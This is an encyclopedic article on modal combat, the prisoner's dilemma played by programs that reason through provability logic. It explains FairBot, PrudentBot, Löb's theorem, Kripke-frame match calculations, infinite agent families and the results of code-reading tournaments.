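# Modal combat: prisoner's dilemma matches between agents that reason by proof

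## Programs that read each other's code and cooperate by proof

Modal combat is a version of the prisoner's dilemma played by computer programs. Each program receives the other's source code before a single round and chooses its move based on what it can prove about the other. Researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed it between 2013 and about 2016. Their central result is that two different programs can cooperate in that single round without leaving themselves open to exploitation.

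In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0, the "sucker's payoff". A player always gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so under standard game theory both should defect. Each then gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would have got if both had cooperated.

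Not everyone has accepted that recommendation. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later used "superrationality" for the idea that similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion and should choose with that in mind. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, concede that this reasoning is controversial and start from the stronger assumption that each player has some ability to predict what the other will do. In the limiting case, each player can read the other's source code.

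### The game and its early solutions

Patrick LaVictoire's LessWrong post *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) describes the game from the programmer's side. You and another player each write a program that takes one input and returns "cooperate" or "defect". Each program runs on the other's source code, and you collect whatever yours wins. The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects.

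CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. It can make this comparison because a program can contain a full description of itself, a technique called quining. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each proposed this solution, and Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out in 2004 that it gives a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only their own. CliqueBot defects against any other program, which therefore earns at most 1, while a second CliqueBot earns 2.

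CliqueBot cooperates only with programs identical to itself, so adding a comment to one copy's code makes both copies defect, as Arbital's *Modal combat* observes. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard's and McAfee's programs would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee used the language of recursion theory. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to anticipate every one of them, and the program itself would still do no reasoning.

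Another obvious approach is to run the opponent's code and see what it does. This works against CooperateBot or DefectBot, but two agents that simulate each other never finish, because X runs Y, which runs X, and so on. To avoid this loop, an agent needs a way to learn the opponent's choice without running its code, and mathematical proof is one.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

The proofs are written in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so statements in PA can describe programs and PA's own proofs. The notation □p means "p is provable in PA", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ is the statement that PA is consistent.

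Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA cannot prove ¬□⊥ unless PA is inconsistent. Adding ¬□⊥ to PA as an axiom gives a stronger system, PA+1. In general, PA+0 is PA itself, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent.

The difference matters even for trivial opponents. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that there is no PA proof of DefectBot cooperating. An inconsistent system proves everything, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent, and therefore that PA has no proof of DefectBot cooperating.

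Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says:

> If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □p → p only for statements p that it can already prove. This is surprising because the formula says only that if p has a proof, p is true, which seems like something PA should be able to prove for any statement. Take p to be 2+2=5, an example LaVictoire uses in discussing *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015). Since 2+2=5 is false, "if it is provable, it is true" amounts to "it is not provable", which asserts PA's consistency. If PA proved that, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2+2=5.

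Gödel's theorem also gives a quick proof of Löb's. Suppose PA proves □p → p, and add ¬p to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□p, meaning that PA has no proof of p. This is equivalent to PA together with ¬p being consistent, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Since adding ¬p to PA produces a contradiction, PA proves p.

### FairBot

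FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call an agent with this property unexploitable.

When FairBot plays FairBot, each one's choice hangs on a proof about the other. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, but so does mutual defection, with each failing to find a proof because the other fails too. Löb's theorem settles the matter. Take two versions, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, by different programmers in different languages. Let A be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the statement "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves each of the following lines:

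1. □A → B, and □B → A. This is just what the two programs do: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other cooperates.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone with a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This chains line 3 to line 2.
5. A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in the place of p.

So PA proves that both cooperate, both programs find the proof they are looking for, and each earns 2. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have similar code. They don't need the same axioms either, as long as they share a base in which the five lines hold. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using PA+1 still cooperates with one using PA plus the axiom that PA is *in*consistent, although the two systems contradict each other.

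No parallel argument leads to mutual defection. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Proving in PA that FairBot defects would therefore require proving that PA has no proof of the opponent's cooperation. That would also prove PA's consistency, which PA cannot do if it is consistent.

FairBot as defined here searches through infinitely many possible proofs, which no real program can do. A finite FairBot checks only proofs up to some length N, and a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs gives the same result if N is large enough. Vladimir Slepnev, who worked out an early version of the argument, guessed that the required proof might have a length of about 10,000, so a blind search would go through something like 2^10,000 candidates. The theory therefore mostly treats agents as if they could consult an oracle about what is provable.

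### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, and gets 2 where it could have had 3 by defecting. Many people's first reaction is that exploiting an unconditional cooperator is nasty, and Barasz and colleagues reply with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and must decide whether to go out. You would prefer to stay at home and infect nobody. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and put you in hospital, with some risk of a full outbreak, though it almost certainly won't. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot. Few people would feel obliged to go out and infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating.

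You aren't told which things in the world are agents, and anything that doesn't respond to predictions about you can be described as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. LaVictoire argues that an agent should not make concessions to rocks for not having fallen on it. This argument assumes that the payoffs already include everything the player cares about. If you valued the virus's welfare as you do your friends', the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Bargaining with the virus might also make sense if it could predict your behaviour and mutate accordingly, because it would then not be a CooperateBot.

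PrudentBot is the agent that Paul Christiano devised to fix the fault. It cooperates if and only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets the 3 points. PrudentBot is still unexploitable, because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent does. It also cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and it needs PA+1 to do so.

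FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which would mean that PA proves a contradiction. So "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA, which is true but which PA cannot prove. If PrudentBot used PA to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot, FairBot would fail the check. PrudentBot would fail it too, because its own defection against DefectBot also depends on PA not proving a contradiction, so two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

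PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so both opponents pass the test. PA can also verify that PA+1 proves what the test requires. PrudentBot's rule against these opponents therefore reduces to FairBot's, and the five-line argument still works. A higher PA+n would also work, and would let more cooperators pass without making PrudentBot less safe.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a larger family. Both have rules that one can write in provability logic (GL, for Gödel and Löb), which is propositional logic with the operator □ added:

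- FairBot: FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)
- PrudentBot: PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

Here DB is DefectBot, and the last part says in the language of PA that PA+1 proves the opponent's defection. A modal agent is any agent X with a rule of the form

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)),

where Z is the opponent, Y₁ to Yₙ are particular other modal agents, and φ is a formula of GL. The definition adds two restrictions.

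Every mention of an opponent's choice must lie inside a □, so an agent may respond to whether cooperation is *provable* but not directly to whether it happens. Without the boxes, two agents with the rule "cooperate if and only if the opponent does" could both cooperate or both defect, and the rules don't determine which. If one of them plays an agent that does the opposite of its opponent, no outcome is consistent. Earlier work by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, which looked for stable combinations of such rules, ran into both problems. When every mention is inside a □, a theorem of GL guarantees exactly one solution, and possible-world models offer a quick way to calculate it.

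The agents Y₁ to Yₙ must also be simpler than X, meaning lower in rank, which prevents circular definitions. An agent of rank 0 refers to no other agents and considers only how its opponent treats it; an agent of rank k refers only to agents of lower rank. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it refers to DefectBot.

PrudentBot needs that reference or something like it, because Barasz and colleagues prove that no agent of rank 0 can provably cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot. Suppose PA proves that a rank-0 agent X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. X's formula depends only on how the opponent treats X, so it gives the same answer in both cases, and X cooperates with CooperateBot. To distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, an agent's formula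 must depend on how the opponent treats some other agent.

The definition also implies that modal agents respond to an opponent's behaviour, not its wording. Suppose PA proves that two opponents make the same choice against every agent. Then any statement about what one of them does is provably equivalent to the same statement about the other, and GL allows provably equivalent statements to be exchanged, even inside a □. The modal agent's formula must therefore have the same truth value for both. CliqueBot treats a reworded copy of itself differently from an exact one, so it is not a modal agent. Modal combat also excludes much odder programs that the unrestricted game allows. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a researcher on the subject, mentions one that cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a".

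### How the work came about

In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Slepnev described programs that cooperate if they find a proof that both will return the same value. He developed the idea further in a 2012 draft, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, and Mihály Barasz and colleagues credit him with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) recounts what followed. LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician, brought an agent called Masquerade to MIRI's workshop in April 2013, and attempts to improve it led to the concept of a modal agent. Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that worked out matches mechanically. Christiano came up with PrudentBot near the end of the workshop, where the participants had begun calling the game "modal combat". LaVictoire announced the results on LessWrong that June. In December Benja Fallenstein found that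 the draft did not adequately show that the result of a match depends only on the two agents' formulas, and supplied the repairs that went into the January 2014 preprint. A shorter version appeared at an AAAI-14 workshop that year. LaVictoire then wrote the 2015 introduction to Löb's theorem, which has a section on modal combat. By November 2016, a run of forum posts, including *A primer on provability logic*, had begun to apply the same logic to decision problems with a single agent. Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Herreshoff were still attending MIRI's workshops that month, according to its *Research Workshops* page.

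## Calculating the result of a match

You can work out the result of a match with pencil and paper in a minute. The two agents' rules form a set of equations in provability logic, with the agents' choices as the unknowns. The match between PrudentBot and FairBot has three unknowns: each agent's choice against the other, and FairBot's choice against DefectBot, which PrudentBot's rule mentions. Such equations have only one solution, not counting provably equivalent ways of writing it, and Barasz and colleagues prove that the agents' actual choices are that solution. You can therefore get the result by solving the equations, without finding the proofs that the agents are looking for.

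The argument uses the fixed point theorem of provability logic, which D. de Jongh and G. Sambin proved independently in 1975. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, the theorem makes self-reference unnecessary. If an equation defines p in terms of itself, and p appears only inside boxes, then some formula that doesn't mention p solves it. For example, p ↔ ¬□p defines Gödel's sentence "this sentence is not provable", and its solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent.

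### A chain of worlds

To find a solution, you evaluate the formulas in a chain of imaginary worlds (a Kripke frame), numbered from 0. "And", "or" and "not" work as usual within each world, and □p is true in world n if p is true in every earlier world. World 0 has no earlier worlds, so every boxed statement is true there, even □⊥.

For example, this method can solve p ↔ ¬□p. In world 0, □p is true, so p is false. Because p is false in world 0, □p is false in every later world, so p is true in all of them. The formula ¬□⊥ is also false in world 0 and true in every other world, so it is the solution.

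Victoria Krakovna's 2015 post *Fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case* gives the worlds a meaning in arithmetic. World n is PA with two extra axioms, □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ and ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it. In world 0, PA is inconsistent. In world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not; in world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. The rule for □ comes from the axiom □ⁿ⁺¹⊥, which means that PA proves □ⁿ⊥. Since □ⁿ⊥ is true only in worlds 0 to n−1, anything true in all of those worlds is provable in world n.

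None of these worlds matches real arithmetic. Each has an axiom that one of the theories PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on is inconsistent, but if PA proves only true statements, these theories are all consistent. We can still find the agents' real moves from the worlds, because each choice changes value only a finite number of times along the chain, and the value it settles on is the real move. Suppose "X cooperates" is false in worlds 0 and 1 and true from world 2 on. PA then proves that X's cooperation is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, which in effect means "this is neither world 0 nor world 1". That is true of real arithmetic, so X really cooperates. With the values reversed, X's cooperation would be equivalent to □□⊥, which is false, so X would defect.

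You can also use the early worlds to work out how strong a system someone would need to predict the agent's move. PA proves a statement about a match if it is true in every world, and PA+n proves it if it is true from world n onwards.

### Four matches

For two FairBots, the equations are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, where A means that FairBot₁ cooperates and B means that FairBot₂ cooperates. Both A and B are true in world 0, because every statement of the form □X is true there. In each later world, both are true because both were true in all earlier worlds.

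| FairBot against FairBot | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot₁ cooperates (□B) | true | true | true | true |
| FairBot₂ cooperates (□A) | true | true | true | true |

Mutual defection would need a false value somewhere, and the chain starts with everything true and never supplies one.

DefectBot does supply one. Its cooperation is false in every world, so FairBot's equation against it becomes "FairBot cooperates ↔ □⊥".

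| FairBot against DefectBot | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot cooperates (⊥) | false | false | false | false |
| FairBot cooperates (□⊥) | true | false | false | false |

FairBot cooperates in world 0 because PA is inconsistent there and proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. It defects in every world from world 1 on, so its move in the match is to defect. Proving this takes PA+1 because FairBot doesn't defect until world 1.

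PrudentBot's rule has two boxes, one for each of its conditions. CooperateBot meets the first condition in every world. But it never defects against DefectBot, so the statement inside the second box, "if PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot", is true only in world 0, where PA is inconsistent.

| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
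| CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true | true |
| If PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
| PrudentBot cooperates | true | true | false | false |

PrudentBot's cooperation holds for one world longer than the false statement, because the truth of a boxed formula at a world depends only on earlier worlds. Proving that PrudentBot defects requires PA+2. Barasz and colleagues found the same result by ordinary proof.

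Against FairBot, you first copy in FairBot's choice against DefectBot from the earlier table.

| PrudentBot against FairBot | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
| If PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot | true | true | true | true |
| FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true | true |
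| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | true |

FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot in world 0 doesn't affect the result, because PrudentBot's test ignores what happens where PA is inconsistent. If the test used plain PA, that cooperation would count. PrudentBot's row would then be true, false, false, and FairBot's would be true, true, false, since it turns false one world later.

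### Why the calculation is fast

Let m be the number of different boxed statements in the equations. All of them are true in world 0, and each can change only once, from true to false. If p is false in some world, □p is false in every later world, because □p is true only when p is true in all earlier worlds.

If no box changes between two successive worlds, no box changes in any later world. The agents' choices depend only on the boxes, so every statement inside a box also has the same value in both worlds. A false statement in the second world would make its box false in the next one, but that statement was also false in the first world, so its box is already false.

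So at least one of the m boxes must become false at every step until the values settle. The values are therefore final by world m, which is m+1 worlds counting world 0. Some matches need all of these worlds, since □ᵐ⊥ has m boxes and doesn't become false until world m. PrudentBot's choice against CooperateBot reduces to □□⊥, so it settles in world 2.

Each world takes one pass through the formulas, so the work grows at most with roughly the square of their total length. That total includes side matches, such as FairBot's with DefectBot, but these are few. If *a* is the number of agents in a group made up of one player and every agent its rule refers to, directly or indirectly, and *b* is the same count for the other player, there are at most *a* × *b* pairings to work out.

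Provability logic in general is much harder. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, notes that deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete, even if the formula contains just one variable. The problem is thus as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. But Pakhomov notes that formulas with no variables can be decided in polynomial time.

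The gap comes from the variables. Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that hold in all finite frames of a certain type, including frames that branch like trees, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Provability Logic*. A variable can be true in any selection of a frame's worlds, so a search for a counterexample may have to try a great many arrangements. Without variables, every formula has the same truth value in any two worlds at the same height, so checking a single chain is enough. The equations for a match contain letters for the agents' choices, but they fix the value of each letter in each world.

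Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that lets users define new modal agents and calculates what they do against each other. Barasz and colleagues used it to check the results in their paper. *A primer on provability logic* says that the logic's PSPACE-completeness "sounds pretty bad", but suggests that the formulas of interest may be too short for it to matter. A better reason not to worry about it for matches is that they use only the variable-free part of the logic, which is easy to decide.

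This speed depends on having the agents' formulas. *Social choice theory and logical handshakes* describes modal agents as programs that can run in polynomial time, which is true for a referee who receives both formulas. An agent that receives only source code would first have to work out which formula, if any, the code obeys, and no method can do that for every program.

### Infinite families of agents

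The bound of m+1 worlds holds only if m is finite. The rule about ranks guarantees this for modal agents, because their chains of references end at rank 0. In the summer of 2015, several researchers at a MIRI workshop and its Summer Fellows Program studied what happens without this rule.

Krakovna's example is an infinite series of ProcrastinationBots. ProcrastinationBot_N cooperates if PA+N proves that its opponent cooperates with ProcrastinationBot_(N+1), so each bot's move depends on how its opponent treats the next bot, and there is no last one. The chain of worlds still determines the result. In world 0 every boxed statement is true, so all the bots cooperate with each other. If they have all cooperated in every world so far, they also cooperate in the next. Any ProcrastinationBot therefore cooperates with any other.

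Drawing on discussions with Kuba Stechly, Kramár (2015) reports in *Infinite Modal Combat* that some infinite families of agents add no new behavior. If all the members of a family share one rule and differ only in which teammates they mention, each behaves exactly like a single finite agent that has the same rule but mentions itself instead. For example, ProcrastinationBots that all used plain PA would be FairBots.

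Results are much harder to calculate for some other families of agents. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Mathematicians had not proved or disproved it when Kramár wrote. CollatzBot₁ always cooperates. For any other N, CollatzBot_N defects if PA proves that its opponent defects against CollatzBot_M, where M is the number after N in the sequence. Otherwise it cooperates.

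When CollatzBot₂₇ plays its own copy, it defects in worlds 0 to 221 and cooperates from world 222 on. The sequence from 27 takes 111 steps to reach 1, and each step takes two worlds because the two players take turns moving along the sequence. If some number never led to 1, its CollatzBot would defect in every world, but however many worlds you filled in, the table wouldn't show whether the bot would cooperate later. Every CollatzBot cooperates with its copy if and only if the Collatz conjecture is true.

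Kramár and Stechly meant to put the whole conjecture into one match, with a ProveCollatzBot that cooperates with itself only if it can prove the conjecture. But as coded, ProveCollatzBot defects whether or not the conjecture is true. To cooperate, it would need PA to prove that CollatzBot₂ cooperates. That means proving that PA has no proof of a certain statement, and hence that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. The plain CollatzBots are enough to show that an infinite family of agents can make the result of a match as hard to calculate as an open problem in number theory.

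They also looked for an agent that many people would want, which they called TailBot. Once a statement fails in one world, its box is false in every later world. So if an opponent defects in world 0 and cooperates in all later worlds, FairBot will defect against it, even though the opponent's real move is to cooperate. Using PA+n instead of PA makes FairBot ignore the first n worlds, but the programmer has to choose n in advance. TailBot would eventually cooperate with every opponent that eventually cooperates for good, however late that happens, and with no others. Kramár calls this the "holy grail of modal combat" and shows that it can't exist.

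If TailBot were possible, so would an agent called EpimenidesBot that defects in exactly the cases where TailBot would cooperate. Two copies of EpimenidesBot playing each other are in identical positions, so they must do the same thing. If both settle on cooperation, each faces an opponent that eventually cooperates, so each should defect. If both settle on defection, or neither settles at all, each should cooperate, so no outcome is consistent with EpimenidesBot's rule.

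EvenBot falls between these extremes. It cooperates only with opponents that first cooperate in an even-numbered world. Kramár says it runs in polynomial time, but he calls the code "not yet polished" and notes that under another numbering it might really be OddBot. No standard modal agent behaves like this, because a standard agent's boxes settle after a limited number of worlds of unbroken defection. If an opponent defects for longer than that and then cooperates from world k onward, the boxes have the same values when the cooperation starts, whatever k is, so the agent's final move can't depend on whether k is odd or even. Kramár left open whether some natural extension of modal combat would include agents like EvenBot but exclude ones like CollatzBot.

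### Payor's lemma

Since 2023, researchers have used the same frames to study another route to cooperation, a lemma by James Payor that is related to Löb's theorem. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) states that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable. In his main example, x is "everyone in the group cooperates". The members cooperate if they can prove that a proof of everyone's cooperation would lead to everyone's cooperation.

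A comment on Critch's earlier post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proves the lemma with frames. Suppose x is false in some world. By the lemma's assumption, □(□x → x) must be false there too, so there is an earlier world where □x is true and x is false. The same argument then gives a still earlier world where x is false, which contradicts □x being true in the previous one.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) uses this pattern to build a version of FairBot that cooperates if PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". The post argues that this is a more natural way to reason, because the proof that two such agents cooperate goes only two worlds deep, compared with four for the original FairBot. The first world is like you imagining your opponent, and the second is like your imagined opponent imagining you.

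However, the agent is not new. *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) points out that Payor's condition is an equivalent formula for FairBot, and the chain of worlds shows why. Both versions cooperate in a world if the opponent has cooperated in every earlier world. In the first world where the opponent defects, "PA proves that I cooperate" is true, because the Payor version has cooperated in every earlier world, but "my opponent cooperates" is false. The statement the Payor version needs to prove therefore fails in that world, and both versions defect in every later world.

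Another question in that post is whether FairBot is the only agent of rank 0 that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. A commenter found another, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Its row against DefectBot is true, true, false, so it starts defecting one world later than FairBot. PA+1 therefore can't prove that this agent defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

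## What tournaments between the bots show

As an illustration, suppose CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot play a round robin in which each also plays a copy of itself. The agents' rules determine every move. Each row shows the points one agent earns.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
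| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

PrudentBot's lead over FairBot comes entirely from its match with CooperateBot, where it scores 3 points. DefectBot also scores 3 against CooperateBot, but only 1 each against FairBot and PrudentBot.

PrudentBot owes that lead to its question about DefectBot, since no agent of rank 0 can exploit CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot.

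*Yet More Modal Combat* proposes an agent that uses a weak and a strong proof system instead of a third party. The agent is meant to defect against CooperateBot and cooperate with some FairBots. If its rule is a formula of GL, the FairBot that uses PA can't be one of them.

### Why there is no best agent

The ranking changes if we add TrollBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues use it to show that a third agent can change how two others compare. TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which gets 2 points from each TrollBot it meets. TrollBot defects against DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, and they defect too, so each gets 1 point per match.

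| Number of TrollBots | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Each TrollBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | – |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 14 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 10 |

With four TrollBots CooperateBot ties with PrudentBot, and with five it wins.

You can build a similar agent to favour almost anyone. Suppose X cooperates with some modal agent W and Y defects against it. An agent that cooperates if PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W will cooperate with X and defect against Y, as long as n is large enough. An agent that looks for a proof that its opponent defects against W will favour Y instead. So for any two modal agents that ever behave differently against a modal opponent, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. This is even easier without the restriction to modal agents, because a program can check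 for X's exact source code and defect against X alone.

PrudentBot also does badly against some opponents less contrived than TrollBot. A commenter on LaVictoire's LessWrong post described a series of "pseudo tit-for-tat" bots. The level-0 bot is CooperateBot. Each higher-level bot simulates its opponent playing the bot one level down, then copies the opponent's move. PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, PrudentBot defects back, and the same happens at every higher level. PrudentBot gets 3 points from level 0 and 1 from every other level, while FairBot gets 2 from each. Over levels 0, 1 and 2, FairBot is already ahead by 6 points to 5.

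Defecting against any of these bots earns an agent one more point in the current match but loses it two points at the next level up. An agent therefore has to give up a point at some lower level to get cooperation at the higher ones, which PrudentBot never does.

JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Its code contains a copy of FairBot's code, and it doesn't check how X treats JustBot itself. A program that cooperates only with that exact version of FairBot can therefore exploit it. JustBot finds the proof, cooperates, and gets 0. Exploiting JustBot this way is the best reply to it, but no modal agent can do so. JustBot and FairBot make the same choice against every modal agent, and modal agents can't respond to differences in wording, so they have to treat the two alike.

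Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K if K is large enough. WaitFairBot_K defects in worlds 0 to K, just as DefectBot does, and from then on it cooperates if PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates with it. The modal agent's choice against DefectBot settles after a limited number of worlds, so if K is large enough, the agent is already defecting in world K. WaitFairBot_K checks that world, so it never starts to cooperate, and both players get 1 instead of 2. FairBot fails even at K = 0. A FairBot that uses PA+1 succeeds at K = 0 but fails at K = 1, and FairBots that use higher systems also fail, but at a larger K.

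Barasz and colleagues still consider PrudentBot "good enough" among the modal agents one might expect to meet. They argue that some things in the world don't respond to predictions and others respond sensibly, but that nobody should expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. They didn't prove this, and they list finding a natural definition of the best modal agent as an open problem.

### Populations that change over time

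A commenter on LessWrong raised another objection, about populations where successful agents multiply and copying errors occasionally change one agent into another. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot earns 2 points in every match, the same as a FairBot, so CooperateBots can accumulate by chance. Once there are enough of them, DefectBots can exploit them and spread, and the commenter expected the population to end up all DefectBots. CliqueBots don't have this weakness, because they defect against any copy that has changed.

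The first half of the argument is right. When CooperateBots outnumber FairBots, a DefectBot earns more than a FairBot, because it scores one point more than a FairBot does against each CooperateBot and one point less against each FairBot.

But an all-DefectBot population isn't stable either. A single FairBot in it earns 1 point per match, like everyone else, but two FairBots earn 2 each when they meet, which puts them ahead. The DefectBots' success also helps the FairBots, because DefectBots exploit CooperateBots but not FairBots. When FairBots outnumber CooperateBots again, DefectBots start to decline. With these payoffs, a cycle seems more likely than a permanent collapse, although chance could wipe out the FairBots for a while.

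The commenter thought PrudentBots would fare no better, because a population of them could first drift to FairBots, which score the same while everyone cooperates. But once CooperateBots appear, any remaining PrudentBots outscore FairBots, because they get 3 points against each CooperateBot and leave it with 0. The collapse could therefore start only after the PrudentBots had almost disappeared. The commenter also pointed out that PrudentBots fail to punish most other kinds of exploitable agent.

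### Tournaments of real programs

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament on LessWrong in which programs could read each other's source code. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. It played a single round against every other entry and had ten seconds to return a move. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent was scored as if the program had defected, so crashing was never better than defecting. The prize was half a bitcoin.

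A proof-based entry was hardly practical, because it would have needed to include a theorem prover and, within ten seconds, prove things about an opponent that might contain its own theorem prover. Some readers suggested that LaVictoire hold a separate tournament for modal agents, using the program that calculates the results of their matches.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's winning program defected 80% of the time and scored 39. The other two cooperated half the time and scored 38 and 36.

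Luck strongly affected the results. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 28 and 26, and the differences came only from their matches against random opponents. One reader then reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the scores.

| Entry | What it did | Original score | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
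| selbram | Simulated its opponent, with an extra check on the code; never cooperated in the original run | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Cooperated at random half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Cooperated at random half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |

The two programs with the best average results mostly defected. Quinn waited nine seconds so that opponents that ran its code would probably use up their own ten seconds and get nothing. Selbram had expected to meet many similar programs and cooperate with them, but selbram's entry did well by defecting against programs that were easy to fool. According to one reader who checked, all but two of the programs that cooperated with it would always have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. One of them cooperated with DefectBot because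 DefectBot's code didn't contain the words "quine", "eval" or "thread".

Random programs also caused trouble for entries that ran their opponents' code, because a random opponent could cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real match. Several commenters thought the people who had worked hardest had prepared for clever opponents but met simple ones. The results are better evidence about that field of entries than about reasoning by proof, which no entry could realistically have used.

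Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, took part in a later tournament on the prediction market site Manifold, where people could also bet on the winner. The rules are in Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*. Programs were at most 240 characters of JavaScript, had one second to choose each move, and could read and run their opponent's code. Modal combat has only one round, but these matches lasted between 1 and 100 rounds, so a program could also punish past defections.

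Of the 62 submissions, 42 competed and the rest were disqualified, many for syntax errors. If every bot had always cooperated, each would have earned 84 points. Only the winner, written by a user called Multicore, scored higher, with about 85. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, came tenth with 66. DefectBot came 26th with 57, and CooperateBot came last with 42.

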